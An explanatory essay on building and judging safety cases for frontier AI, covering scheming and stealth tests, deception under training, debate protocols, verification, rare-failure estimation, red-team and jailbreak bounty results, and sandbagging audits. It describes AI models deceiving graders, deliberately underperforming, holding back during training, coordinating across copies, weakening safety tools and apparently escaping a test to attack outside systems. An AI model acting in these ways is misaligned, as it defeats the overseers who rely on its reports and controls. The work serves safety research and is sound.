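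Good results also become outdated quickly. Phuong and colleagues limited their conclusion to immediate successors within four months, and developers keep working on the abilities in question because planning and an understanding of context make a model more useful as well as better at scheming. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case with the same premise about stealth and situational awareness, beside a note that any future version is expected to drop the inability argument. That seems right for frontier models, whose safety cases should not rely mainly on this argument, but a developer could still use it for a weaker model with recent test results.

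### The argument from what training rewards

If a model can scheme, a developer can try to show that it is not inclined to. The third of Anthropic's 2024 sketches does this by examining which behavior the model's training rewards. It covers only a model that the developer uses to monitor or grade other models, and its experiment is hypothetical.

A model first learns to predict large amounts of text, and so learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them deceptive. Developers then train it further to be helpful, honest and harmless. The sketch assumes that a second model scores the answers and that training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This could strengthen a deceptive character that scores well.

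To find out, the developer gives the model a private scratchpad that the scoring model cannot see. The developer also adjusts the model to reason deceptively between 10% and 90% of the time at the start of training, so that there are both deceptive and honest examples to compare. A weaker, trusted model then sorts the scratchpads into deceptive and honest ones. In the sketch, honest answers score higher on average, and deception becomes steadily rarer as training continues.

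The average alone could mislead. Suppose half the answers are honest and score 1.0, 45% contain clumsy deception and score 0.5, and 5% contain skilful deception and score 1.5. Deceptive answers would average only 0.6, yet training would make skilful deception more common. The developer in the sketch therefore also groups the deceptive answers by type and checks that no type scores higher than the average group of honest answers.

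The conclusion rests on three background assumptions, which Anthropic calls plausible but not watertight:

- **The model was not already deceptive.** Before this training, it did not consistently deceive when monitoring or grading. The experiment cannot show this, so the developer needs separate evidence.
- **The scratchpad reveals what training rewards.** If training rewarded deception that the model worked out silently, it would also reward deception worked out on the scratchpad. This fails if silent reasoning is more capable than written reasoning. The scratchpad may also misrepresent the model's reasoning, especially if the developer trained on its text to set the initial rate of deception.
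- **Changes in character show up during training.** If training made the model more deceptive in use, it would become more deceptive in training as well. Anthropic gives a possible exception, in which training makes the model rely more on planning and the planning leads to scheming only in unfamiliar situations.

The last assumption matters most for what the experiment implies about goals. Rewards depend on what a model does, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that values honesty and a model that is honest because honesty scores well would get the same reward in training, but they might behave differently once nobody is scoring them. The experiment can therefore rule out one way of acquiring bad goals without showing which goals a model has.

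Training could also leave some deception in place. If a model deceives 1% of the time before training, and training neither rewards nor punishes this, the rate may stay at 1%. Anthropic suggests that this may be acceptable in a model that grades tests, since it could change the result by at most one percentage point. It would not be acceptable in an agent that could cause a disaster with one action. Anthropic also deliberately chose a simple kind of training, but expected the best public models to have been trained on long tasks with rewards for the outcome. Such training gives a model more opportunities to benefit from deception, so a developer would have to repeat the analysis before applying the conclusion to those models.

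### Routes to harm that nobody listed

If a threat model leaves out a route to harm, every step in the safety case can be correct and the conclusion still false. Balesni and colleagues recommend involving a wide range of experts and updating the threat model as research advances, but they note that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring a threat model is complete.

Phuong and colleagues considered three routes to harm, in which a model sabotages code, research or the decisions of the people it advises. Barrett and colleagues made their own list and found several others. In one, engineers rely increasingly on a model until nobody understands the software well enough to notice a fault, which could happen even if the model has no bad goals. In another, a model quietly weakens the company's safety tools, and a more capable successor exploits the weakness months later. In a third, an employee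 carelessly gives a coding agent too much access, and a reviewer approves a change that brings down services used by hospitals and airlines. For this third route, the agent needs to be good at writing code, while stealth and situational awareness would help but aren't necessary.

Comparing independent lists of routes to harm can give a rough idea of how many are missing. Suppose the developer of the biology model in the running example asks two teams to list routes from the model to a severe attack. One team finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, so together they have 14. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12 routes, or two thirds. If its 10 routes are also two thirds of all routes, there are about 15, and one is still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the teams worked independently. If they have similar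 training, they will tend to find the same routes and miss the same ones, so the estimate will be too low.

A missing route may not matter, because the safeguards may block it along with the known ones. Taking this into account, the developer in the example puts the probability that its threat model missed an important route at 5%. The developer reached this figure by judgement, informed by the two lists, rather than by formula. The 5% is not the probability of an attack, since someone would still have to find the route and succeed.

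### Assumptions that nobody stated

An argument can also fail when its authors know about a route to harm but take for granted that something blocks it. For example, developers testing how well an AI agent can carry out cyberattacks may let it practise attacks because they assume it cannot reach real targets.

Developers can let an agent practise attacks in a test of this kind because they assume it is isolated from real targets. Here the agents could reach both outside systems and one another. An assumption that OpenAI would quickly notice an escape would also have been wrong. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that the company did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

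In their judgement, the agent would need skill at hacking and long-term planning, while stealth and situational awareness would help but aren't necessary. The agent could therefore still escape even if Phuong and colleagues are right that it lacks stealth and situational awareness.

Another easily overlooked assumption is that copies of a model act separately. Companies design their oversight with a lone dishonest employee in mind, but Barrett and colleagues warn that many copies of a model, each with limited access, might together achieve what no single copy could. If copies exchanged messages during a test, their results would not be independent, which would also undermine the statistics in the previous section.

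Developers can reduce this risk by writing such assumptions down as claims. For example, an engineer can check the claim "The agents cannot reach any system outside the test" before the test and monitor it while the test runs. If developers leave the assumption unstated, they don't have to provide evidence for it, so nobody has a reason to check it. They will still miss some assumptions, because people leave out the ones that seem too obvious to mention.

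### Why researchers disagree about the same data

AISI wrote in 2024 that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and how well particular safety methods work. For example, they disagree about whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them, and whether people can supervise models more capable than themselves, even with help from AI. The answers affect what a test result means, so researchers can accept the same data and draw different conclusions from it.

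A small calculation with invented numbers shows how. Two researchers each start with a 20% probability that a model is capable of dangerous scheming. The model then fails every stealth test. Both think a harmless model would fail them all 95% of the time. One trusts the tests and thinks a dangerous model would fail them all only 10% of the time. The other puts this at 70%, thinking that a dangerous model would often fail on purpose or that the tests measure the wrong skills.

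By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is dangerous is now:

- for the researcher who trusts the tests, (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 3%;
- for the sceptic, (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 16%.

They agree about the data and started with the same view, yet one now thinks the danger is about six times as likely as the other does. Repeating the same tests would not settle their disagreement, because the sceptic would expect a model that fails on purpose to fail again. An experiment could bring them closer together if it addressed the assumption they disagree about. For example, researchers could train a model to hide a known ability and check whether the testers can find it.

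Barrett and colleagues reasoned in a similar way about Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking whether each result was more likely if the safety claim was true than if it was false. They chose not to publish numbers because the necessary probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged the argument by the standard for deploying a model, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. People who agree on how strong a safety argument is may still disagree on whether it is strong enough for the decision at hand.

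## What can mathematics prove about a frontier model?

Anyone who accepts the assumptions of a valid proof has to accept its conclusion, so a proof can settle questions that tests leave open. But a theorem is about a mathematical object, such as an idealised game or a formal description of a program, so a developer who relies on one in a safety case also needs evidence that the real system satisfies the theorem's assumptions. That evidence is usually empirical or conceptual.

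A proof that the program around a model can never open a network connection is only about the program's code and a set of rules for how computers execute it. The safety case also needs evidence that the company runs this version of the code, that the operating system and hardware follow the rules, and that "network connection" covers every way of getting data out.

### A safety case built on debate

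In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues made theory about training the central evidence of a safety case. They believe no earlier sketch had done this. Their hypothetical model is slightly better than humans at AI research, and an AI company uses it for its own research. The main danger they consider is that the model sabotages this research, for example by faking results.

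People cannot reliably reward good work if they cannot tell whether it is good. In debate training, one AI system gives an answer and another tries to find flaws in it. A judge decides who won, and the developer trains both systems to win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. The second system says that one function returns a wrong value, and the argument narrows to which version of a library the company runs. A human judge can check this without understanding the rest of the code.

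In the sketch, one copy of the model advises researchers but cannot run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developer then resets the datacentre. The case for this second copy rests on four claims:

| Claim | Main support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible | Proof that good strategies exist at a realistic cost; measurements showing that training has levelled off | No reliable way to show that the model did not hold back |
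| A model that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers | Proof about the rules of the game; trial debates with human judges | Systematic errors by judges |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training after deployment | The developer has to set this training up correctly |
| Errors at this rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | The deployment setting, threat modelling and a calculation | Slow or coordinated sabotage |

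The first claim is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy. Plateauing rewards are weak evidence for this, because a model might be exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a high-scoring strategy so that training does not reinforce it. A developer could check for this by freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust guarantees against exploration hacking a major gap, but they describe their belief that it is the main obstacle as "mostly a hunch".

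One way to support the claim about wrong answers is to imagine an exhaustive debate in which a judge rules on every possible argument and counterargument. That debate would be far too long to run, so a proof has to show that the real debate reaches nearly the same answers. Someone also has to argue that the exhaustive debate's answers would be right. They might not be, because a false argument could use a word in different senses in different branches, and no judge would see both. Judges may also share biases. Trial debates on questions with known answers can reveal some of these biases, although the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

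Human judges would be too slow for all this training, so another AI model imitates them. The sketch suggests testing whether this model can scheme, as a way to argue that it does not misrepresent human judgement. The mathematical case therefore contains an inability argument like the one that outside reviewers criticised in Gemini's case.

While the model is in use, the developer keeps running debates on its answers and actions and training it on the results. If a single decision can cause a loss of at most ρ and the developer retrains after every k decisions, then with a perfect training objective the total loss over T decisions is in theory at most roughly ρ × k × √T. A hundred times as many decisions would raise this limit only tenfold. The result is useful only if ρ is small, because retraining cannot undo a catastrophe.

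The last claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model takes 1,000 actions in each run, gets 0.1% of them wrong, and needs ten wrong actions in one run to sabotage a paper. It then averages one error per run, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 9 million. But a scheming model could make no errors in nine runs and ten in the next, sabotaging a tenth of the papers with the same average error rate. So a bound on the average is not enough without evidence that the model cannot concentrate its errors in a few runs. The resets are meant to stop runs from coordinating, but Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, by reasoning alike.

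They do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. Even a complete version would not cover the biology model in the running example, since a single answer to a capable attacker might contribute to a severe attack. For a system like that, the argument from continued training fails, as does the argument that harm requires many errors.

The experimental support is also thin. In the cited experiments, which run up to 2024, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked. Experiments in which the debaters had little or no such advantage did not show the same benefit. This matters because a superhuman model's advantage may lie in its reasoning rather than in access to a document. Most of the experiments also used a single dataset and simple debates that did not break questions down very far.

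### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater may be able to win with an argument that both sides know is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges, 2 to 30, 31 to 60 and 61 to 89, and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater has to pick out the false claim, which is the one about the last range, because 8,051 = 83 × 97.

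Factoring a four-digit number is easy. For a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, a fast test can show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Both debaters know that one of the ranges contains a factor, but neither knows which. If the honest debater picks the wrong range, the dishonest one appears to be right, even though an exhaustive debate would expose the lie.

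The prover-estimator protocol changes what the honest debater has to do. The prover breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only has to give a probability for each. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim, and human judgement decides the last round.

If Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges, Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it. Bob's probability was then off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range in the same way, his next error will be about one point. Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob is, so this strategy earns her very little.

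### What the debate theorems assume

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every smaller claim and her argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who wins on average, whether or not her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each smaller claim has a probability of at most e of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × e of being wrong (this ρ is unrelated to the one above). If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

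The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct. This makes debate less useful but not less safe. It could be a serious limitation in AI research, where a conclusion may depend on a long chain of steps.

A further theorem states that in every approximate equilibrium of a certain kind, Alice answers correctly with a probability of more than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. For this to hold, the share of questions on which Alice cannot answer all the smaller claims must be at most ε / ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate, and so must the share with unstable arguments. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if each assumption fails on at most about 1 question in 410,000. With two levels, the limit is 1 in 6,400. It would be very hard to show by experiment that an assumption about open-ended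 research questions fails this rarely. The protocol might still work well if the assumptions fail more often, but this theorem would no longer guarantee it.

Another limit is that the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so "comparable computing power" is a fair description only when Alice divides each claim into a few parts.

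The proof also shows that a good Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him. It constructs him step by step, and each step uses the true answers, which nobody has. A developer still has to show that ordinary training produces a Bob this good, and the theorem provides no evidence of that. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still say that the central empirical question is how to apply their ideas in training experiments with language models.

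Published proofs can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of this paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and are now co-authors. Readers of a safety case that cites a new theorem should ask who has checked the proof. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim the safety case needs.

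*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can honestly follow the rules and still disclose undesirable information in the transcript. A theorem about correct answers does not rule this out, so a safety case would need a separate argument about what the debaters might disclose.

### Proofs about the system and the world around it

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system can do to the world, regardless of what its training rewarded. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components for producing such proofs. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a guaranteed bound on the probability that it does.

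The difficulty depends largely on the specification. The developer of the biology model might specify that every answer passes through a filter before it reaches a user. The world model then only has to describe the software that delivers the answers. If the specification is that nobody uses the biology model to carry out a severe attack, the world model also has to cover what people learn from the answers, what they could have found elsewhere, and what they can do in a laboratory.

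Critics can object that nobody knows how to write such a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model does not have to be complete, but should cover every effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. For example, a model of a robot arm might assume that the arm can reach slightly further than it can. This works well when the overestimate is small. But if the developer of the biology model assumes that any biological fact might enable an attack, the only system that meets the specification is one that never discusses biology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

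A narrower specification makes a proof easier, but it leaves more of the safety case to other evidence. For example, a proof that every answer passes through a filter does not show that the filter recognises dangerous answers, so the developer has to establish that by testing. The proof also stops applying if the developer switches the filter off.

Verifying the neural network itself is harder still. One basic method follows ranges of values through the network. If two inputs x and y each lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1. This covers infinitely many inputs at once, which no test can do. But it can lose information. If two units both copy x, their difference is always 0, yet a verifier that tracks only the ranges calculates that it lies between −1 and 1. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to be useful.

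A verifier can avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. In a network whose units can each be on or off, 30 undecided units give more than a billion cases. Better methods rule out many cases together, but in the worst case the number to check still grows exponentially with the number of undecided units. For a language model, it is also unclear what to prove, because nobody has formally defined an answer that helps someone build a weapon.

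Supporters can respond that developers don't have to verify the whole network. *The Singapore Consensus* describes turning part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that a computer can verify. Its analogy is a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their own mother. The method could work for skills that people can state as rules, but general conversation and open-ended research seem much more like recognising a face. The document also describes building systems from small verified components, starting with the hardware.

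AISI noted in 2024 that advocates of such proofs consider them necessary for sufficient safety. The advocates may be right about systems that could cause a catastrophe with a single action, since no realistic number of tests could show that the risk is low enough. But even if a proof is necessary, it may not be possible. For current frontier models, the most practical targets for proof are probably components such as access controls and the software that isolates an agent, where a proof could support one claim in a larger safety case.

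### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Mathematics can also help a developer estimate failure rates so low that, by the rule of three, measuring them directly would take millions of tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether much smaller samples could be enough.

Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two or four layers, which are tiny compared with frontier models. They estimated the probability that a model would choose a particular token (a word or word fragment) as its next output. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or pieces of computer code. The tokens they studied had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the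 model.

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by choosing inputs that make it more likely, then correcting for that choice. It weights each success by the probability of its input under the original distribution, divided by the input's probability under the distribution used for sampling. Suppose 1% of the chosen inputs produce the output, and the average weight of those successes is 1 in a million. The estimated probability is then 1% × 1 in a million, or 1 in 100 million.

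Importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the output. Activation extrapolation avoids the search by using the model's internal activity. It splits the activity recorded on each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

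*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests a different method on the same small models, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If an event requires passing nine thresholds in turn, and one in ten of the cases that reach each threshold passes it, the event's probability is 1 in a billion. At each threshold, the method keeps the patterns of internal activity that came closest to producing the rare output and generates variations of them. The method was often more accurate than activation extrapolation under scoring that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally.

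The errors were still large. Depending on the method and setting, their spread across tokens was between 0.6 and 3.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which means factors of about 4 to 1,250. If the true probability were 1,250 times an estimate of 1 in 100 million, it would be 1 in 80,000. A safety case that needed a limit of 1 in a million could not rely on that estimate.

Parulekar and Liu found that activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities, so they suggest that an auditor concerned with catastrophes might prefer it even if another method is more accurate on average. They warn that their own method can find patterns of internal activity that no real text would produce, and that it is "not a formal safety-certification method". Nobody has tested whether its results hold for models of modern size.

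In principle, a developer could calculate a failure rate from a network's weights without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple networks with many units in each layer and random weights, using less computation than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the calculation must account for. Wu and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that similar methods can match any other form of estimation if they can use a record of the training.

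Other recent methods estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, which is closer to what a safety case needs than the probability of a single token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer a copy of the model towards unsafe answers, collect its responses, and correct for the steering. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it can make the copy so different from the original that the correction becomes unreliable. According to a forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

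In one experiment, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 500 responses with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. This is a useful check for failures that happen once in a few hundred responses. It cannot show that the method is accurate for failures that happen once in a million, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain none. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the computation to partial answers that look likely to lead to the rare event. It describes rare-event analysis of language models as still at an early stage.

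A safety case also needs an estimate of how the risk grows as more people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each of a set of prompts is to produce a harmful answer, then examines how the highest of these probabilities rises as the set grows. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* reports that the logarithm of this highest probability followed a power law, which the researchers used to extrapolate to larger sets of prompts.

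As an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, a probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4.8. The exponent has shrunk by a fifth. If it shrinks by a fifth again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of about 10^−3.1, or 1 in 1,200. A developer could make this forecast without testing all 100,000.

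The forecast assumes that later prompts will resemble the ones tested. Jones and colleagues hope that past use will be representative for many kinds of risk, and suggest drawing the test prompts from earlier usage or a small trial release. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* raises the concern that the pattern may come mostly from the mix of prompts in the dataset rather than from the model. If so, a new group of users, such as attackers, could invalidate the forecast even if the model stayed the same.

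## What does it show when a red team fails to break a safeguard?

Attackers look for inputs that a developer's tests and forecasts left out, so developers also pay people to attack a model before release. If a red team gets dangerous help from the model, the safeguard has a flaw, but if it gets none, either there is no flaw or the team missed it. AISI therefore wants a positive argument that the team's search was reliable.

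### How far a failed search lowers the probability of a flaw

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the safeguard has a serious flaw, and d the probability that the red team finds the flaw if it exists. The team can come back with nothing in two ways. Either there is a flaw and the team misses it, with probability p × (1 − d), or there is no flaw, with probability 1 − p. Given that the team found nothing, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a flaw at:

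p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The developer of the biology model in the running example puts p at 30% and d at 90%. The probability of a missed flaw is 3% and the probability of no flaw is 70%, so the probability of a flaw after the team finds none is 3/73, or 4.1%. If d were 50%, that probability would be 15/85, or 17.6%. A team with no chance of finding the flaw would leave it at 30%, however long the team worked.

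In its safety case, the developer uses 4.1% as the probability that the safeguards have a serious flaw nobody has found. Neither this figure nor the 5% for a missing route to harm is the probability of an attack.

A developer may also be unsure about d. Suppose it is 80% confident that d is 90%, but sees a 20% chance that its red team lacks some crucial skill and that d is only 20%. The average is 76%, and the probability of a flaw after a failed search is 9.3%. Raising d from 90% to 100% in the first case would reduce this to 6.4%, while confirming that d is 90% would reduce it to 4.1%. In this case, the developer would gain more by confirming the team's skill than by improving it.

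The starting probability needs support too. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found some way round every system it had tested by late 2025. If a "flaw" means any bypass at all, p is close to 100%, and a failed search helps little. With p at 95% and d at 90%, the probability of a flaw would still be 66%. The developer has to define a serious flaw more narrowly, for example as one that a realistic attacker could find and that would help with most of the steps of a severe attack. AISI's red team used to need only minutes to find a method that worked across many harmful requests, but needed several hours with newer models. How much risk remains when a bypass takes experts several hours to find depends on who attacks the deployed model.

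### What the developer has to show about the search

A claim that d is 90% needs evidence on six points:

- **Skill.** The team is at least as capable as the attackers the safety case is concerned with.
- **Incentive.** Its members gain more from finding and reporting a flaw than from giving up early or keeping it to themselves.
- **Time.** The search lasts longer than a realistic attacker would need. If a flaw takes 30 hours to find, a 20-hour search will miss it.
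- **Access.** The team can use the model at least as freely as an attacker could, and knows what an attacker could learn about the safeguards.
- **Freedom to adapt.** The team can change its approach after each failure. According to *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the remaining weaknesses of these two models came mainly from attacks that adapt, while the safeguards stopped nearly all of one fixed kind.
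- **Similarity to real attackers.** The team tries to obtain what an attacker would need, from the system that the developer will actually release.

A red team can be stronger than real attackers on one of these points and weaker on another. Anthropic's bounty programme, which pays outsiders to attack its safeguards, has examples of both.

### Anthropic's bounty programme

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in the bounty programme look for universal jailbreaks, which bypass the safeguards for the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic concentrates on these because someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with many steps to build such a weapon.

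For the first round, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics and experienced red teamers, and estimate that 183 actively took part. To succeed, a participant needed one method that would extract answers to ten questions. Rewards were up to $15,000 per report. Participants knew how the system was built, and most could revise a report once after learning which of their answers had counted.

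They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model, though nine answered more than six questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

This is strong evidence about the prototype they attacked, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. The failure to break it does not show that a filter loosened enough for release would also hold. Participants also had little reason to look for a more powerful attack, because they earned their reward once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted one.

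Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on a public red-teaming round that the company ran in February 2025. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

The public round therefore succeeded with fewer estimated hours than the first, which is a good reason not to treat hours as a measure of d. Unlike the first round, it was open to the public, it lasted a week instead of two months, all its questions concerned chemical weapons, and an automated grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Two rounds are too few to tell which of these changes mattered most.

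Anthropic says the grader made the task easier than a real attack, since a real attacker would have to try the instructions to check them. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. In these two respects, the public round was a harder test of the safeguards than a real attack would be, so a failure to break them would have been unusually good evidence.

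Anthropic then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in an invitation-only round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025), and participants moved on to Claude Opus 4 that May. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give results for four versions of the classifiers. They count a flaw as high-risk if it extracts answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. In their table, a universal jailbreak must do this for all eight.

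| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws found | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so a company could use it, unlike the first round's safeguard. Participants attacked the production version for about 1,736 hours, and the one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find.

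The number of flaws found fell with each version, but this does not show that the production version is more robust than the two-stage one, because the production version also faced the fewest attempts. At the two-stage version's rate of about 9 flaws per million attempts, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 flaws on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The comparison with the previous generation is more convincing, because at that version's rate the chance of finding one or none would be only about 12%. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which overstates the evidence if, as is likely, participants repeat and refine their own ideas.

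The results for the two-stage version also depended heavily on the red teamers' skill. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A safety case based only on the bounty would have been wrong about this version.

A public bounty for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, involved about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions turned up nothing.

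Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or any jailbreak without permission, even if Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak. Secrecy makes sense for working attacks, but it means that a reviewer who wants to judge the team's skill and effort depends on the developer for evidence, unless the developer gives them confidential access to the records.

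### Planting flaws to measure the search

A developer can measure d by planting known flaws and counting how many the red team finds. Software engineers have long done this with bugs and call it error seeding.

Suppose the developer in the example secretly builds 20 flaws into test versions of its safeguards, and the red team finds 18. That gives the 90% used above. But with only 20 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 68% to 99%, so the probability of an undiscovered flaw could be anywhere from about 12% down to 0.5%. If the team found every planted flaw, the developer could use the rule of three to bound the team's miss rate. The team would have to find all of about 30 planted flaws for the developer to claim with 95% confidence that d is at least 90%.

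The larger problem is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. A developer can plant only flaws that someone has thought of, and the dangerous flaws may be ones that nobody has thought of. The measured d is therefore probably too high. A developer can reduce this bias by giving a new red team an old version of the safeguard with real, unpublished flaws that took earlier teams a long time to find.

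Running the same search on several companies' models provides a similar check. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the non-profit FAR.AI, describes 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 publicly known techniques, on each of four models. The search found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. More than $14,200 of searching found none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

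The hundreds of successes show that the search could find flaws, so the two clean results can't be explained by a search that did not work at all. But the successes are poor evidence of how likely the search was to find any flaws in the stronger models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Other developers already defend against the techniques that broke Grok and Gemini, so any flaws left in these two models are probably of a different kind. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum that a model can meet without being secure.

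### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the planted flaw is in the model itself. A red team prepares several models, some with a hidden flaw, and a blue team has to find the flawed ones without knowing how each model was trained. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blinded game of this kind in 2025. It inspired a game at the UK institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which the red team could make the task harder by building harmless models that looked suspicious.

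The hidden fault was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. After a practice game, the red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a password. The organisers could use the password to confirm that these two models still had the ability. The other three performed as well as they could, but two of them behaved oddly in other ways, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

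The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model. It also had to support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

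In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. The only model it recommended for deployment was a sandbagger.

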